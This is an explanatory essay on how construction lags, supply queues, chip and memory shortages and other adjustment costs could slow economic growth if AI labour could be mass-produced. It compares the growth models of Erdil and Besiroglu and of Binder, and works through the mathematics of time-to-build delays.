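# Adjustment costs in rapid automation: building facilities, reorganising production and sustaining accelerating output

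## Why mass-produced AI labour could speed up growth, and what could slow it

Adjustment costs are the extra time, money or lost output that come from changing the scale or organisation of production quickly. A manufacturer that doubles its capacity in one year pays more for builders and machine tools than one that takes ten years. It also has to wait for the new plant to start operating, and loses some production while staff and suppliers learn the new arrangement. These costs slow growth modestly in an economy that grows by a few percent a year, but they could matter much more if AI systems and the robots they control could do nearly all human work. Factories could then produce labour as they produce other goods, and standard growth models predict that output could rise by 30% a year or more.

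No economy has mass-produced AI labour yet. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder judges that current AI systems are well short of doing all human work at a competitive cost. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek found little evidence in economic data that machines had begun to drive growth by themselves. The argument is about how fast output could grow if AI could replace workers.

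### Why a fixed workforce limits growth

An economy produces output using labour and *capital*, the stock of buildings, machines, chips, robots and other manufactured goods used in production. People consume most of the output and invest the rest, and the invested share is the *savings rate*. Investment can add machines but not people, so as capital accumulates, each worker has more equipment to use and each additional machine adds less output.

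Growth models commonly assume that 1% more capital raises output by about 0.3%, and 1% more labour raises it by about 0.7%. Doubling the capital stock with the same workforce therefore raises output by only 23%. The next doubling takes twice as much investment and again raises output by 23%. Wear and tear grows in step with the stock, until replacing old machines takes all the savings and the stock stops growing. After that, output per worker rises only as technology makes workers more productive. Trammell and Korinek put that improvement at about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. Binder uses the same limit to explain why Americans consume about four-fifths of their output and why most investment replaces worn-out capital, since extra factories would have no workers to staff them.

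Labour is the one major input that savings cannot increase. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives this as the reason electricity, cars and computers did not noticeably speed up growth. AI labour, meaning work done by AI systems on computer chips or by robots they control, would remove this limit. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) describes it as labour-like in production, because it performs a worker's tasks, and capital-like in accumulation, because an investor can buy more of it. Once savings can double both machines and workers, output doubles too, and the next doubling is no harder than the last. In Trammell and Korinek's limiting case, where machines can replace people in every task, growth depends on the savings rate and on "how many machines a machine can build per year".

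A quantity's *doubling time* is how long it takes to double at its current growth rate. The International Monetary Fund's July 2026 forecast, which Australian Industry Group (2026) summarises, puts world growth at 3.0% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. *Explosive growth* means world output growing by at least 30% a year, about ten times today's rate, with a doubling time of 2.6 years. More precisely, Erdil and Besiroglu count a year as explosive if world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes rebounds from disasters. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in June 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu required growth of ten times the past century's annual rate, sustained for at least a decade.

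### Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model

The simple model behind the 30% figure comes from Erdil and Besiroglu. (The economist Robin Hanson had reached a rate of about 40% a year in 2001, by a related route.) They leave technological progress out altogether. Annual output Y depends on the number of workers L, human or artificial, and on ordinary capital K:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here A is a constant that stands for the general productivity of the economy. People save a share s of output and spend it on two things, ordinary capital and AI workers, which cost c dollars apiece. Long-run growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes to AI workers and 30% to everything else, in line with the exponents. With that split, each dollar of assets supports a constant amount of output, however large the economy becomes, so output grows at a steady rate in proportion to s. To set A, Erdil and Besiroglu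 use the US economy of 2019, in which 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion a year. The growth rate g then comes to

g ≈ 1262 × s × c^(−0.7)

With c = 15,000 and s = 0.2, 15,000^0.7 is about 838, and 1262 × 0.2 / 838 gives about 30% a year. The savings rate, s, is ordinary for a Western country. The price, c, is what it cost in 2023 to buy hardware that can do about 10^15 computing operations a second, which the researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimates is equivalent to what a human brain does.

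This result requires an economy with very few assets relative to its output. If assets grow at rate g and the growth is funded by saving a share s of output, total assets must equal s/g years of output. Here that is 0.2/0.30, or about 0.67 years, including the AI workers. The US economy in the calibration had 3.5 years of output in ordinary capital alone. Ordinary capital makes up only 30% of the smaller figure, or about $6,400 of buildings and machines for each AI worker, compared with roughly $390,000 for each American worker in 2019. The formula allows this because it lets labour replace equipment at any ratio, so when workers become cheap, the economy uses many of them and little else. It is hard to see a steelworks or a power grid running that way. The formula's exponents describe an economy with close to today's capital per worker, and the worked example has about one-sixtieth of that.

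The growth rate is also sensitive to the price of an AI worker. If the estimate of the brain's computing power is ten times higher, which is within Carlsmith's range, c rises to $150,000 and growth drops to 6% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth then looks unlikely at 2023 prices, though they expect hardware to keep getting cheaper. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's technical account of his calculation, implies a lower price. An employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so hardware that runs all the time can cover about four jobs. His server prices, including data-centre construction, come to about $3,300 per worker. At that price, the formula gives growth of 87% a year. Neither price includes the cost of a robot body.

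Depreciation matters more than Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implies. They leave it out as negligible, yet they spread the cost of their chips over three years of use. If all assets wore out at 30% a year, replacing them would absorb all of the 30% growth in the worked example. They note that a savings rate of 0.4, which some East Asian countries have reached, would restore the result.

### Binder's self-reproduction rate

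Binder models physical production and assumes that cheap labour cannot replace equipment. He uses an *input-output table*, the official accounts of what industries buy from one another, covering 398 sectors of the US economy in 2017. He adds records of the plant and equipment that each industry holds and how fast it wears out. From these he calculates how fast the whole economy could expand if people reinvested all of its output. This is called the self-reproduction rate, or the von Neumann growth rate.

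Suppose an economy makes a single all-purpose good, and $100 worth of plant produces $120 worth of it a year. Production uses up $50 of that output as materials and energy, and another $10 replaces worn-out plant. The remaining $60 can become new plant, so the economy can grow at a rate of 0.6 a year. With 398 sectors, supply must cover these same uses for every good at once. The steel industry, for example, must supply enough for all industries' production and repairs, and for the new machines and buildings that the assumed growth rate requires. The same holds for cement, motors and electricity. A higher assumed rate increases these requirements, and the maximum growth rate is the highest at which some mix of industries can still meet them. That mix has a large share of construction and machinery and is very different from today's economy.

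Each industry in the calculation buys computing instead of human labour and, for physical jobs, robots at $30,000 each. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the following rates, which depend on how intensively the economy uses its equipment.

| Use of equipment | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) | Growth rate if robots and computing cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in current operations | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.33 |
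| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Round the clock, with realistic downtime | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week, no downtime | 1.26 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

These rates compound continuously, so 0.56 a year means that output rises by 75% in twelve months, and 0.79 means a rise of 120%. Binder expects an autonomous economy to fall between the last two rows. At the $30,000 price, ordinary plant limits growth much more than robots and chips do, since even with free labour the first and third rates would be only 0.61 and 0.85.

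The two benchmarks are further apart than they look, because Binder's rates assume that nobody consumes anything. If people in Erdil and Besiroglu's model also saved everything, its economy would grow at 1.5 a year, two to three times as fast as Binder's at current or round-the-clock use. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, which roughly fits the assumption that growth falls in proportion to reinvestment. On that assumption, an economy using 2017 methods that reinvested a fifth of its output, after replacing worn-out plant, would grow by about 12% to 17% a year. That is several times today's rate but well below the explosive threshold, which would require reinvesting between a third and a half of output.

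The speed of growth therefore depends a good deal on who saves and how much. Binder expects rivalry to push reinvestment up. Of two equal countries able to grow at 0.8 a year, one that reinvested everything would produce about twice as much after two years as one that reinvested half. Trammell and Korinek add that people who live on capital income currently save more than people who live on wages, so a shift of income towards machine owners could raise the savings rate. But workers' savings pay for part of the early investment, and Edhan and Hellman argue that automation may cut wages before machine owners earn enough to finance the next round alone. They call the point at which machine income suffices "automation breakaway". Rapid automation that starts well before that point could reduce its own funding.

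Binder also measures growth differently from Erdil and Besiroglu. Binder counts physical output and chooses not to convert it into GDP, because goods that machines make in vast numbers would become very cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth in terms of measured world output. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, expects the fastest-growing industries to make up a smaller share of GDP as their prices fall, unless demand for their products grows dramatically. Factories could therefore multiply at roughly Binder's rates while official GDP figures rose more slowly.

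### What the benchmarks leave out

Both headline figures are *frictionless growth rates*, meaning they assume that new capital works immediately and costs the same however fast it is built, though both works test delays separately. An actual economy would face at least five frictions. Construction lags tie up money and materials in half-finished plants. Building faster raises unit costs, because firms pay for overtime and rushed deliveries and rely on suppliers already at capacity. The mix of industries has to change, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow at its maximum rate. Firms have to reorganise their work around AI before they get its full benefit. If growth is to keep accelerating, each doubling of output leaves less time than the last for these adjustments.

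A friction may simply postpone fast growth. If an economy spends three extra years preparing and then doubles every year, its output at any later date will be an eighth of what it would otherwise have been, but it will grow just as fast. A friction that lowers the growth rate does more damage over time. If output doubles every two years instead of every year, after a decade it will be 32 times its starting level instead of about 1,000 times. The most severe possibility is that growth never reaches 30% a year.

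Binder regards the slow spread of AI through firms as a delay, and considers a few years' delay trivial compared with the uncertainty over when such AI will arrive. Besiroglu similarly argues that tasks that resist automation hold back output only until machines can do them, and that the suppressed gains then arrive quickly.

That reasoning holds if the machine economy can keep reproducing itself after the delay, but not if automation brings a single large gain. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which AI becomes almost limitlessly productive at 90% of all tasks, people do the rest, and output rises 100-fold. Spread over ten years, that gain amounts to growth of 58% a year, but over fifty years it is under 10% a year. They concede that a long enough delay would prevent explosive growth in this case.

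Some economists doubt full automation more than they doubt the speed of adjustment. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains will be delayed because growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that hold up all the others. Jones and Tonetti (2026) study automation's part in past American growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and likewise conclude that weak links restrain explosive growth. Binder replies that if one task in twenty still needs people, workers from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow twenty-fold before labour runs short again. Moving and retraining most of the workforce would itself be a very large adjustment.

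Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", including materials, training data, permits, licences and the time experiments take, to slow the economy in different places at once. He does not think any single obstacle would be enough to prevent explosive growth, so his case rests on their combined effect. He also distrusts growth models this far outside the conditions they describe, a concern that applies to Erdil and Besiroglu's example, in which equipment per worker changes sixty-fold. Given AI that could do most or all human work, he put the chance of explosive growth at 10% to 20%, while Besiroglu put it at 65%. On Binder's figures, with everything reinvested and equipment running round the clock, small losses from frictions would have to add up to two-thirds of the 0.79 rate to bring growth below 30% a year. With half reinvested, they would have to add up to a third of the remaining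 rate.

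## How long factories, chip plants, data centres and power supply take to build

Builders can finish a large car factory in under six months, while a chip plant commonly takes about two years. These are *construction lags*, the time between committing resources to new capital and its first useful output. Firms also wait for permits, a grid connection and suppliers to fill earlier orders, and those waits can be longer than the building work.

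### From decision to full output

A developer first needs a site and permission to build on it. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) lists seven requirements for chip plants, including ground with little seismic activity, because vibration disturbs the machines. A modern plant also needs around five million gallons of water a day and a steady electricity supply. The most advanced plants can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. The developer then applies for a grid connection and orders equipment. Builders put up the shell, and technicians install the machines and connect them to power, water and gases. During *commissioning*, operators test the equipment and adjust it until it works reliably. Output then rises to its normal level over weeks or months.

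Some of these steps can overlap. Firms can order machines before construction starts and train staff while it is under way. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, expect workers for robot factories to finish their training within a year-long build. A large site can also open in stages. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the construction of AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site would open in March 2026 and the whole site by September 2027, so the first buildings could run for 18 months while construction continued. The total time depends on the longest sequence of steps that cannot overlap, usually building the shell, installing the equipment, commissioning it and raising output to full capacity.

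Equipment generally costs more than the building. VerWey puts the shell at 20% to 40% of the investment in a new chip plant, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is IT hardware. The equipment also takes time to install. Semiconductor Digest describes chip plants with 2,000 machines, each needing an average of 50 connections to pipes and cables. For data centres, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, to allow for interior work, server racks and networking.

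Adding workers cannot speed up every step. Binder's data include two weeks for precast concrete to cure, and he lists curing furnace linings and conditioning chemical catalysts among the steps that have a minimum physical duration. At chip plants, engineers also need time to learn how to raise the *yield*, the share of chips that work, by changing the process and checking the results. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in production, so engineers who wait for finished chips can complete only about four rounds of correction a year, though tests during production catch some faults earlier.

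### Assembly plants and chip plants

Tesla's factory in Shanghai is the usual example of a fast build. Binder says it took 168 days to construct, and Denain and Rivière count eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars. They think a similar plant in China could realistically be built in six to nine months if cost were no constraint, though Chinese plants usually take 10 to 12 months. Outside China, comparable projects typically take two years or more.

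Much of that difference disappears when a manufacturer converts an existing plant. A US car plant can convert its whole assembly operation in 6 to 10 months, according to Denain and Rivière. Ford's 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant took 8 to 10 months to switch from petrol to electric vehicles. But the supply of suitable plants is limited, and each converted plant stops making its old product. Conversion is therefore more useful at the start of an expansion than for doubling output repeatedly.

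Chip plants take longer in every region. VerWey found that about 635 new plants built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, or nearly 1.9 years, from the start of construction to the start of production. Regional averages ranged from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia, with South Korea at 620, Taiwan at 654, China at 701 and the Americas at 736. These times exclude permits and design work before construction, and most of the time taken to reach normal yield afterwards. The sample also excludes expansions of existing plants, which leading firms often choose.

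The average time to build a chip plant depends on more than engineering. In the US, it rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, which VerWey blames partly on permit rules that require long assessments. In China, it fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. Larger plants do not necessarily take longer. China's 32 largest, each able to process at least 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) a month, took 655 days on average.

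More recent comparisons also show faster building in Asia. Semiconductor Digest reports that a very large plant in Taiwan took about 20 months to build, whereas plants in the US take 38 months and those in Europe 34, from permitting and design to the first wafers. Construction also costs about twice as much in the US. If the Taiwanese figure leaves out permitting, the real gap in time is smaller.

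Financing can also delay projects. TrendForce, a market research firm, reviewed three large American projects and found that all had fallen behind their original targets. TSMC's plant in Arizona was a year late, and Intel had moved its Ohio plant from 2025 to the end of 2026. Samsung had postponed its Texas plant to 2025 because it had not received US subsidies, and a delay of that kind is weak evidence of how fast builders can work.

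### Data centres and power supply

The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026. Large sites in general take from just over one year to about 3.6 years, according to Epoch AI figures reported in GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). The developer of OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas plans to reach 1.2 gigawatts (GW), more than Seattle uses on average, two years after starting work. Quartz (2026) listed five gigawatt-scale sites due to open in 2026, and xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had the shortest target build time, at 12 months.

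xAI's earlier Colossus 1 is the speed record. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives its reported construction time as 122 days, after xAI had heard that it would take two years. But xAI put Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory. The 122 days are therefore comparable with Epoch AI's 150-day allowance for fitting out a finished building, and not with a build on empty land.

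SpaceX, which now runs the Colossus sites, had 3.6 GW under construction in early November 2026 and aims for about 13 GW in 2027, according to Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) in *Elon Is Doing It Again*. They think this is possible and have identified sites for more than 9 GW. But SpaceX would have to start and finish building most of the capacity within about 14 months, close to the fastest time in Epoch AI's range.

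Getting power to a data centre often takes longer than constructing the building. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites figures from the property firm JLL showing that the shell of a US data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build in most markets, while the average wait for power is four years. At those rates, a developer who started both on the same day would wait two years or more for power after finishing the shell.

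Many developers avoid this wait by generating their own electricity. Stargate Abilene will run on its own gas generators at first and connect to the grid later. Epoch AI adds that xAI may have installed gas turbines before it had permits for them. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of gas capacity that developers plan to build for data centres' own use, and another 200 GW of new fossil-fuel plants for the grid. Epoch AI expects all US AI data centres to need only 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, so many of the planned plants may be built much later or never. The plants need gas turbines and transformers, and Binder notes that makers of both have backlogs of several years, so developers who generate their own power still have to wait for turbines.

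Epoch AI calculates that 30 GW is about 5% of average electricity generation in the US and 2.5% in China, but about 90% in the UK. Most countries would have to build power plants before they could build 30 GW of data centres.

The table gives the main build times. They are measured between different stages of a project, and most end at first output, before the facility reaches its normal level of production.

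| Facility | What the time covers | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Shanghai car plant | Construction | 168 days | Binder |
| Tesla's Shanghai car plant | Groundbreaking to trial cars | 8 months | Denain and Rivière |
| New assembly plant, China | Construction and equipment | 6–9 months at best, usually 10–12 | Denain and Rivière |
| New assembly plant, most Western countries | Construction and equipment | 2 years or more | Denain and Rivière |
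| Existing US car plant | Conversion to a new product | 6–10 months | Denain and Rivière |
| Chip plants, world average, 1990–2020 | Start of construction to start of production | 682 days | VerWey |
| Chip plants, US average, 2010–2020 | Start of construction to start of production | 918 days | VerWey |
| Very large chip plant, Taiwan | Construction | About 20 months | Semiconductor Digest |
| Chip plants, US and Europe | Permitting and design to first wafers | 38 and 34 months | Semiconductor Digest |
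| Colossus 1 data centre | Fitting out an existing building | 122 days (reported) | Epoch AI |
| Large AI data centres | Construction to operation | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | GlobeSt |
| Power for a US data centre | Average wait | 4 years | Lovely |
| Large transformer | Manufacture only | About 3 months | Binder |
| Large transformer or gas turbine | Order to delivery | Several years | Binder |

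### Build time and queue time

Transformers have the widest gap between build time and queue time. Binder's growth calculation includes the three months of manufacture but not the years of waiting, because the wait depends on how many other orders came first. In an economy that already had the mix of industries for maximum growth, transformer makers would have enough capacity to meet demand and would deliver a few months after an order. An order on a waiting list also ties up no steel or copper, unlike a half-built factory.

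This is reasonable for the long-run rate Binder calculates, but a buyer in a boom still has to wait. Suppose transformer makers can produce 100 units a year and orders jump to 200. The backlog then grows by 100 units a year. After two years it stands at 200, and a new customer faces a two-year wait for a product that takes three months to make. If the makers respond at once by building plants that open after two years and double their capacity, the wait falls to one year. It stays there because output only matches new orders, and the backlog will clear only if capacity rises above demand.

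Queue time is thus largely time spent waiting for factories that suppliers did not start building earlier. When orders double every year, suppliers must double their capacity every year just to keep the wait from getting longer. They must also commit to new plants well before the orders arrive, and may hesitate if they doubt that the boom will last.

A single buyer can often skip the queue by paying more. This may be why the largest AI data centres open in under two years even though the average wait for power is four years. Their owners can afford private gas plants and outbid other customers for turbines. But each turbine they buy is one that another customer does not get, so the record build times of the richest buyers are a poor guide to how fast the whole economy could expand.

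Queues matter most in the transition from today's economy to a fast-growing one. They delay fast growth if suppliers eventually catch up, and they hold down the growth rate for as long as suppliers lag behind. An estimate of the long-run growth rate can leave queues out, but a forecast of the first five or ten years has to include them.

### Whether chips and memory would hold back everything else

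Some critics of Binder's calculation expect the most advanced chips to be the main bottleneck. They doubt that the chip industry, which is very complex and slow to expand, could double its output every year with current technology. The shortage might appear only after several doublings, or it might affect only leading-edge chips, because firms can expand production of older types more easily. Making leading-edge chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip and which only the Dutch firm ASML sells. VerWey notes that a single machine fills 40 freight containers and travels on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

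Binder replies that chips are a small share of the physical capital an automated economy would need, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. On his central estimate, the computing for one worker costs about a ninth as much as a robot body. He also argues that the economy can compensate for long lead times by making the chip industry larger. But he has not studied the industry in detail, and he accepts that his calculation could miss a bottleneck within a broader sector.

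His reply works well for an economy that has already been growing fast for some years. If chip capacity doubles every year and a plant takes two years to build, the plants under construction must have three times the capacity of those in operation. With a build time of 38 months, they must have eight times the capacity. An economy could build this much if chip plants were a small part of its capital. But today's chip industry does not have that much capacity under construction, and the low share of chips in a firm's costs is little help if the firm cannot get them. In the early years of fast growth, the supply of chips for AI depends on how much production other users can give up and how soon new plants open.

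By that standard, memory is a tighter constraint than logic chips, which do the calculating. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. AI firms could get many more logic chips by outbidding makers of phones and computers, but they already take nearly all the high-bandwidth memory and packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes all three memory suppliers as effectively sold out and expects the bottleneck to last through 2027. Memory for consumer devices is also short, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects new supply to take several years.

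The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has nevertheless risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Binder's automated economy would take longer than nine months to double even if its equipment ran round the clock except for realistic downtime. This comparison overstates how much faster the chip industry is expanding, because part of its gain comes from better designs and Binder holds technology fixed.

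Better use of chips also raises output. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, still appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026). The shortage therefore reflects rapid growth in demand, and output has more than doubled each year despite it.

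Epoch AI has also estimated how many AI agents these chips could run at once, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the number at 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. Li and Bye (2026) explain the method in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They convert these shipments into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 processors, then multiply by the number of agents each processor can run at once.

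Because agents can run all week, Li and Bye equate their running time to the working hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The US has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a more efficient model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, matching the hours of 8 billion full-time workers. These figures measure hours, not the quality of the work. Li and Bye also warn that data-centre construction could delay when the chips start running.

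Li and Bye's estimate lends Binder some support. If AI agents could do a worker's job, the chips shipped by the end of 2027 could supply at least as many hours of work as all American knowledge workers. Physical work would then be limited more by robots, factories and power than by computing. Unlike Binder's cost figure, the estimate does not depend on comparing chips with human brains, because it is based on how many agents real hardware can run.

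Binder's assumptions suggest that the power required is also manageable. He assumes that a server using about 12 kilowatts has enough computing power to replace about 130 workers. Replacing 180 million workers, the US workforce in Erdil and Besiroglu's example, would take about 1.4 million servers and 17 GW, which is less than Epoch AI expects US AI data centres to use by late 2027. However, estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. If each worker took ten times as much computing as Binder assumes, the servers would need about 170 GW, roughly a third of average US electricity generation. Chips and power could then hold back the rest of the economy for years. The dispute depends much more on how much computing a job requires than on how long a chip plant takes to build.

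### What round-the-clock robot construction could shorten

Human crews set all the records in the table. They built Tesla's Shanghai plant in 168 days, fitted out Colossus 1 in 122 days and finished a very large Taiwanese chip plant in about 20 months. AI managers could plausibly help ordinary projects approach these times through better scheduling and fewer mistakes. But thousands of projects might not be able to go as fast at once, since a flagship project can probably secure the best crews and the earliest deliveries.

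Binder goes further and assumes that robot crews could build large industrial structures in three to six months by working day and night and making more of the parts off site. A simple calculation suggests that this is possible for an assembly plant. Suppose a plant takes 12 months, of which nine depend on the hours that crews work and three go on curing, calibration and testing. If crews worked all 168 hours of the week instead of 50, the nine months would shrink to 2.7 and the whole project would take 5.7 months. Robots that also worked three times as fast as people would reduce the total to 3.9 months, including the three that extra labour cannot shorten. The split between nine months and three is illustrative, and no robot workforce has yet tested such a schedule on a large plant.

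Binder also removes all permit and administrative time. AI could prepare applications much faster, but governments would have to agree to shorten or abolish their reviews. VerWey, who favours faster permits, accepts that the reviews protect the environment and local communities, which companies do not always have a financial reason to do. Governments might waive reviews in a race with a rival country, or tighten them if residents objected to construction on an unfamiliar scale.

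Binder's assumptions are boldest for chip plants. He expects AI to cut both commissioning time and manufacturing time to about a third. An advanced chip would then take 30 days to make instead of 90, and engineers could complete about twelve full rounds of correction a year instead of four. Cutting American build times from 38 months to near Taiwan's 20 would mostly mean copying what builders have already done. But a plant that reached normal yield within a year would need faster production machines and faster learning, and round-the-clock construction doesn't provide either.

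## What construction delays do to the growth rate

An unfinished factory has already used steel, concrete and machine time, but it produces nothing until it opens. At today's growth rates, this delay ties up only a small share of capital. Suppose every new plant opens two years after investors pay for it. In an economy growing by 3% a year, about 6% of the capital paid for is unfinished at any moment. If output doubles every year, the unfinished share is three-quarters, as it was for chip plants, because the total capital paid for quadruples while each plant is being built.

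Economists call this friction *time to build*. Kydland and Prescott (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, used it to explain business cycles. They changed a standard growth model so that new capital took more than one period to construct, and fitted it to quarterly postwar US data. They considered both this assumption and another about how readily people shift leisure between periods crucial to the model's surprisingly good fit.

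They studied fluctuations around a slow trend. In a standard model with a fixed workforce, a construction lag changes when output arrives but does not affect long-run growth, which depends on technology and population. An automated economy, however, grows by using capital to make more capital, so a longer wait for each new plant slows growth for as long as the growth lasts.

### A fixed delay

The simplest case is an economy that makes one all-purpose good and has working capital K. It invests rK a year, after replacing worn-out plant. If new capital worked at once, the stock would grow at the rate r, the frictionless growth rate. Now suppose that output invested at time t becomes working capital only at time t + τ. The capital that starts work today comes from investment made τ years ago, when the economy was smaller. If the economy grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller then by a factor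 of e^(−gτ), where e is about 2.718. The yearly addition to capital is therefore rK × e^(−gτ). It must also equal gK, since capital grows at the rate g, so

g × e^(gτ) = r

The same equation can be written as g = r × e^(−gτ), where r is the frictionless growth rate and e^(−gτ) is the share of paid-for capital that is already working. A longer delay slows growth, but slower growth reduces the share of capital that is unfinished, which offsets part of the loss.

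Trial and error is enough to solve the equation. With r = 0.8 and a delay of one year, a guess of g = 0.49 gives 0.49 × e^0.49 = 0.49 × 1.63 = 0.80, which matches r. The table gives other cases, including r = 0.3, the rate in Erdil and Besiroglu's worked example.

| Delay from investment to output | Growth rate if r = 0.8 | Share of capital working | Growth rate if r = 0.3 | Share of capital working |
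|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 100% | 0.30 | 100% |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 74% | 0.26 | 88% |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 61% | 0.24 | 79% |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 47% | 0.20 | 67% |

A two-year delay cuts the faster growth rate by more than half but the slower one by only a third. The first months of delay reduce growth the most. With r = 0.8, the first six months lower the growth rate by 0.21 a year and the next six lower it by another 0.10. After ten years, an economy with a six-month delay is about 380 times its starting size, compared with 3,000 times without the delay.

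An economy might take some time to settle at these rates. Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous Growth and Time-To-Build*, studied an economy in which output is proportional to capital and construction takes a fixed time. He proved that it has only one steady growth path and approaches it through oscillations. If many firms start plants in the same year, the plants also open together. Output and investment then jump, which produces another cluster of openings one construction period later. Each successive cluster is smaller relative to the trend, but growth in the early years could be well above or below the formula's figure.

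### Average waits and build times

The delay in the formula is the average time between spending a dollar on a plant and the plant opening. This is usually shorter than the construction time, because builders pay for foundations early and for the last machines shortly before opening. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore uses about half the construction time as the delay. If a factory takes six months to build and spending is even, the delay ranges from six months for the first materials to almost zero for the last, and averages three months.

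Treating a build as a fixed delay of half its length is a good approximation for short builds. If a project spends evenly over T years, adding up the waits gives an exact growth rate of ln(1 + rT)/T, where ln is the natural logarithm. With r = 0.8, a one-year build gives 0.588, compared with 0.594 for a fixed six-month delay. A four-year build gives 0.36, compared with 0.38 for a fixed two-year delay. The approximation understates the loss from long builds because the earliest spending waits longest, and in a fast-growing economy the loss from waiting rises more than in proportion to the length of the wait.

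Firms rarely spend evenly over the course of a project. *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations* compares the original version of Kydland and Prescott's model, in which projects use resources evenly over four periods, with one in which firms use few resources in the first period while they plan. The version with planning accounts better for the persistence of American booms and slumps. Late spending also reduces the loss of growth. If a one-year project spends nothing in its first three months and then spends evenly, the average wait between spending and completion falls from 6 months to 4.5, and growth with r = 0.8 is about 0.63 instead of 0.59. Chip plants and data centres may lose even less growth, because most of their cost is equipment that arrives after the shell is up.

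A delay after construction, however, adds its full length to the average wait between spending and output, because investors have already paid for everything. A plant that takes a year to build and six months to test has an average wait of 12 months, the same as a plant that takes two years to build and works immediately. Bringing a plant up to full output can therefore slow growth as much as building it, even if it takes only half as long.

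Two projects that take equally long from announcement to opening can have very different effects on growth. Time spent waiting for a permit before committing any money doesn't enter the formula because, like time in an order queue, it ties up no materials. A finished data centre without a grid connection slows growth far more, particularly if its owner has already bought the chips.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's gradual delay

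Erdil and Besiroglu treat delays differently in an appendix to their growth model. They assume that actual investment, I, moves gradually towards the amount that people currently save, sY:

dI/dt = η(sY − I)

The constant η measures how quickly investment responds, and 1/η is the average delay. If the average is two years, half of any year's savings becomes working capital within about 17 months, but 5% takes more than six years.

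On a steady growth path, capital grows at the rate g, so I = gK. Savings are sY = rK, because r is the rate at which capital would grow if all savings worked at once. Investment itself also grows at the rate g, so dI/dt = g × gK. Substituting these into the equation and dividing by K gives g² = η(r − g), whose positive solution is

g = (η/2) × (−1 + √(1 + 4r/η))

Rearranging this gives g(1 + g/η) = r, which is easy to compare with the fixed-delay equation, g × e^(gτ) = r. For delays of the same average length, the gradual version always reduces growth less, because e^x is greater than 1 + x for any positive x. With r = 0.8 and an average delay of two years, growth is 0.43 under the gradual delay and 0.38 under the fixed one. The gradual version is somewhat optimistic, because it assumes that part of each investment starts producing immediately, which is true of few real plants.

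In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, where η equals r, growth falls to 0.618 of the frictionless rate. They expect actual delays to average a few years. They argue that the loss is much smaller than the uncertainty about savings and productivity, and conclude that it can be "safely ignored", perhaps while choosing slightly more cautious values for the other parameters.

Their worked example falls short of 30% annual growth once these construction delays are included. With r = 0.30, η equals r when the average delay is 3.3 years, and growth falls to 0.19 a year. With an average delay of two years, growth falls to 0.21, a continuous rate at which output rises by about 23% in twelve months. A 30% rise requires a rate of 0.26, and an average delay of less than seven months is enough to bring growth below that rate.

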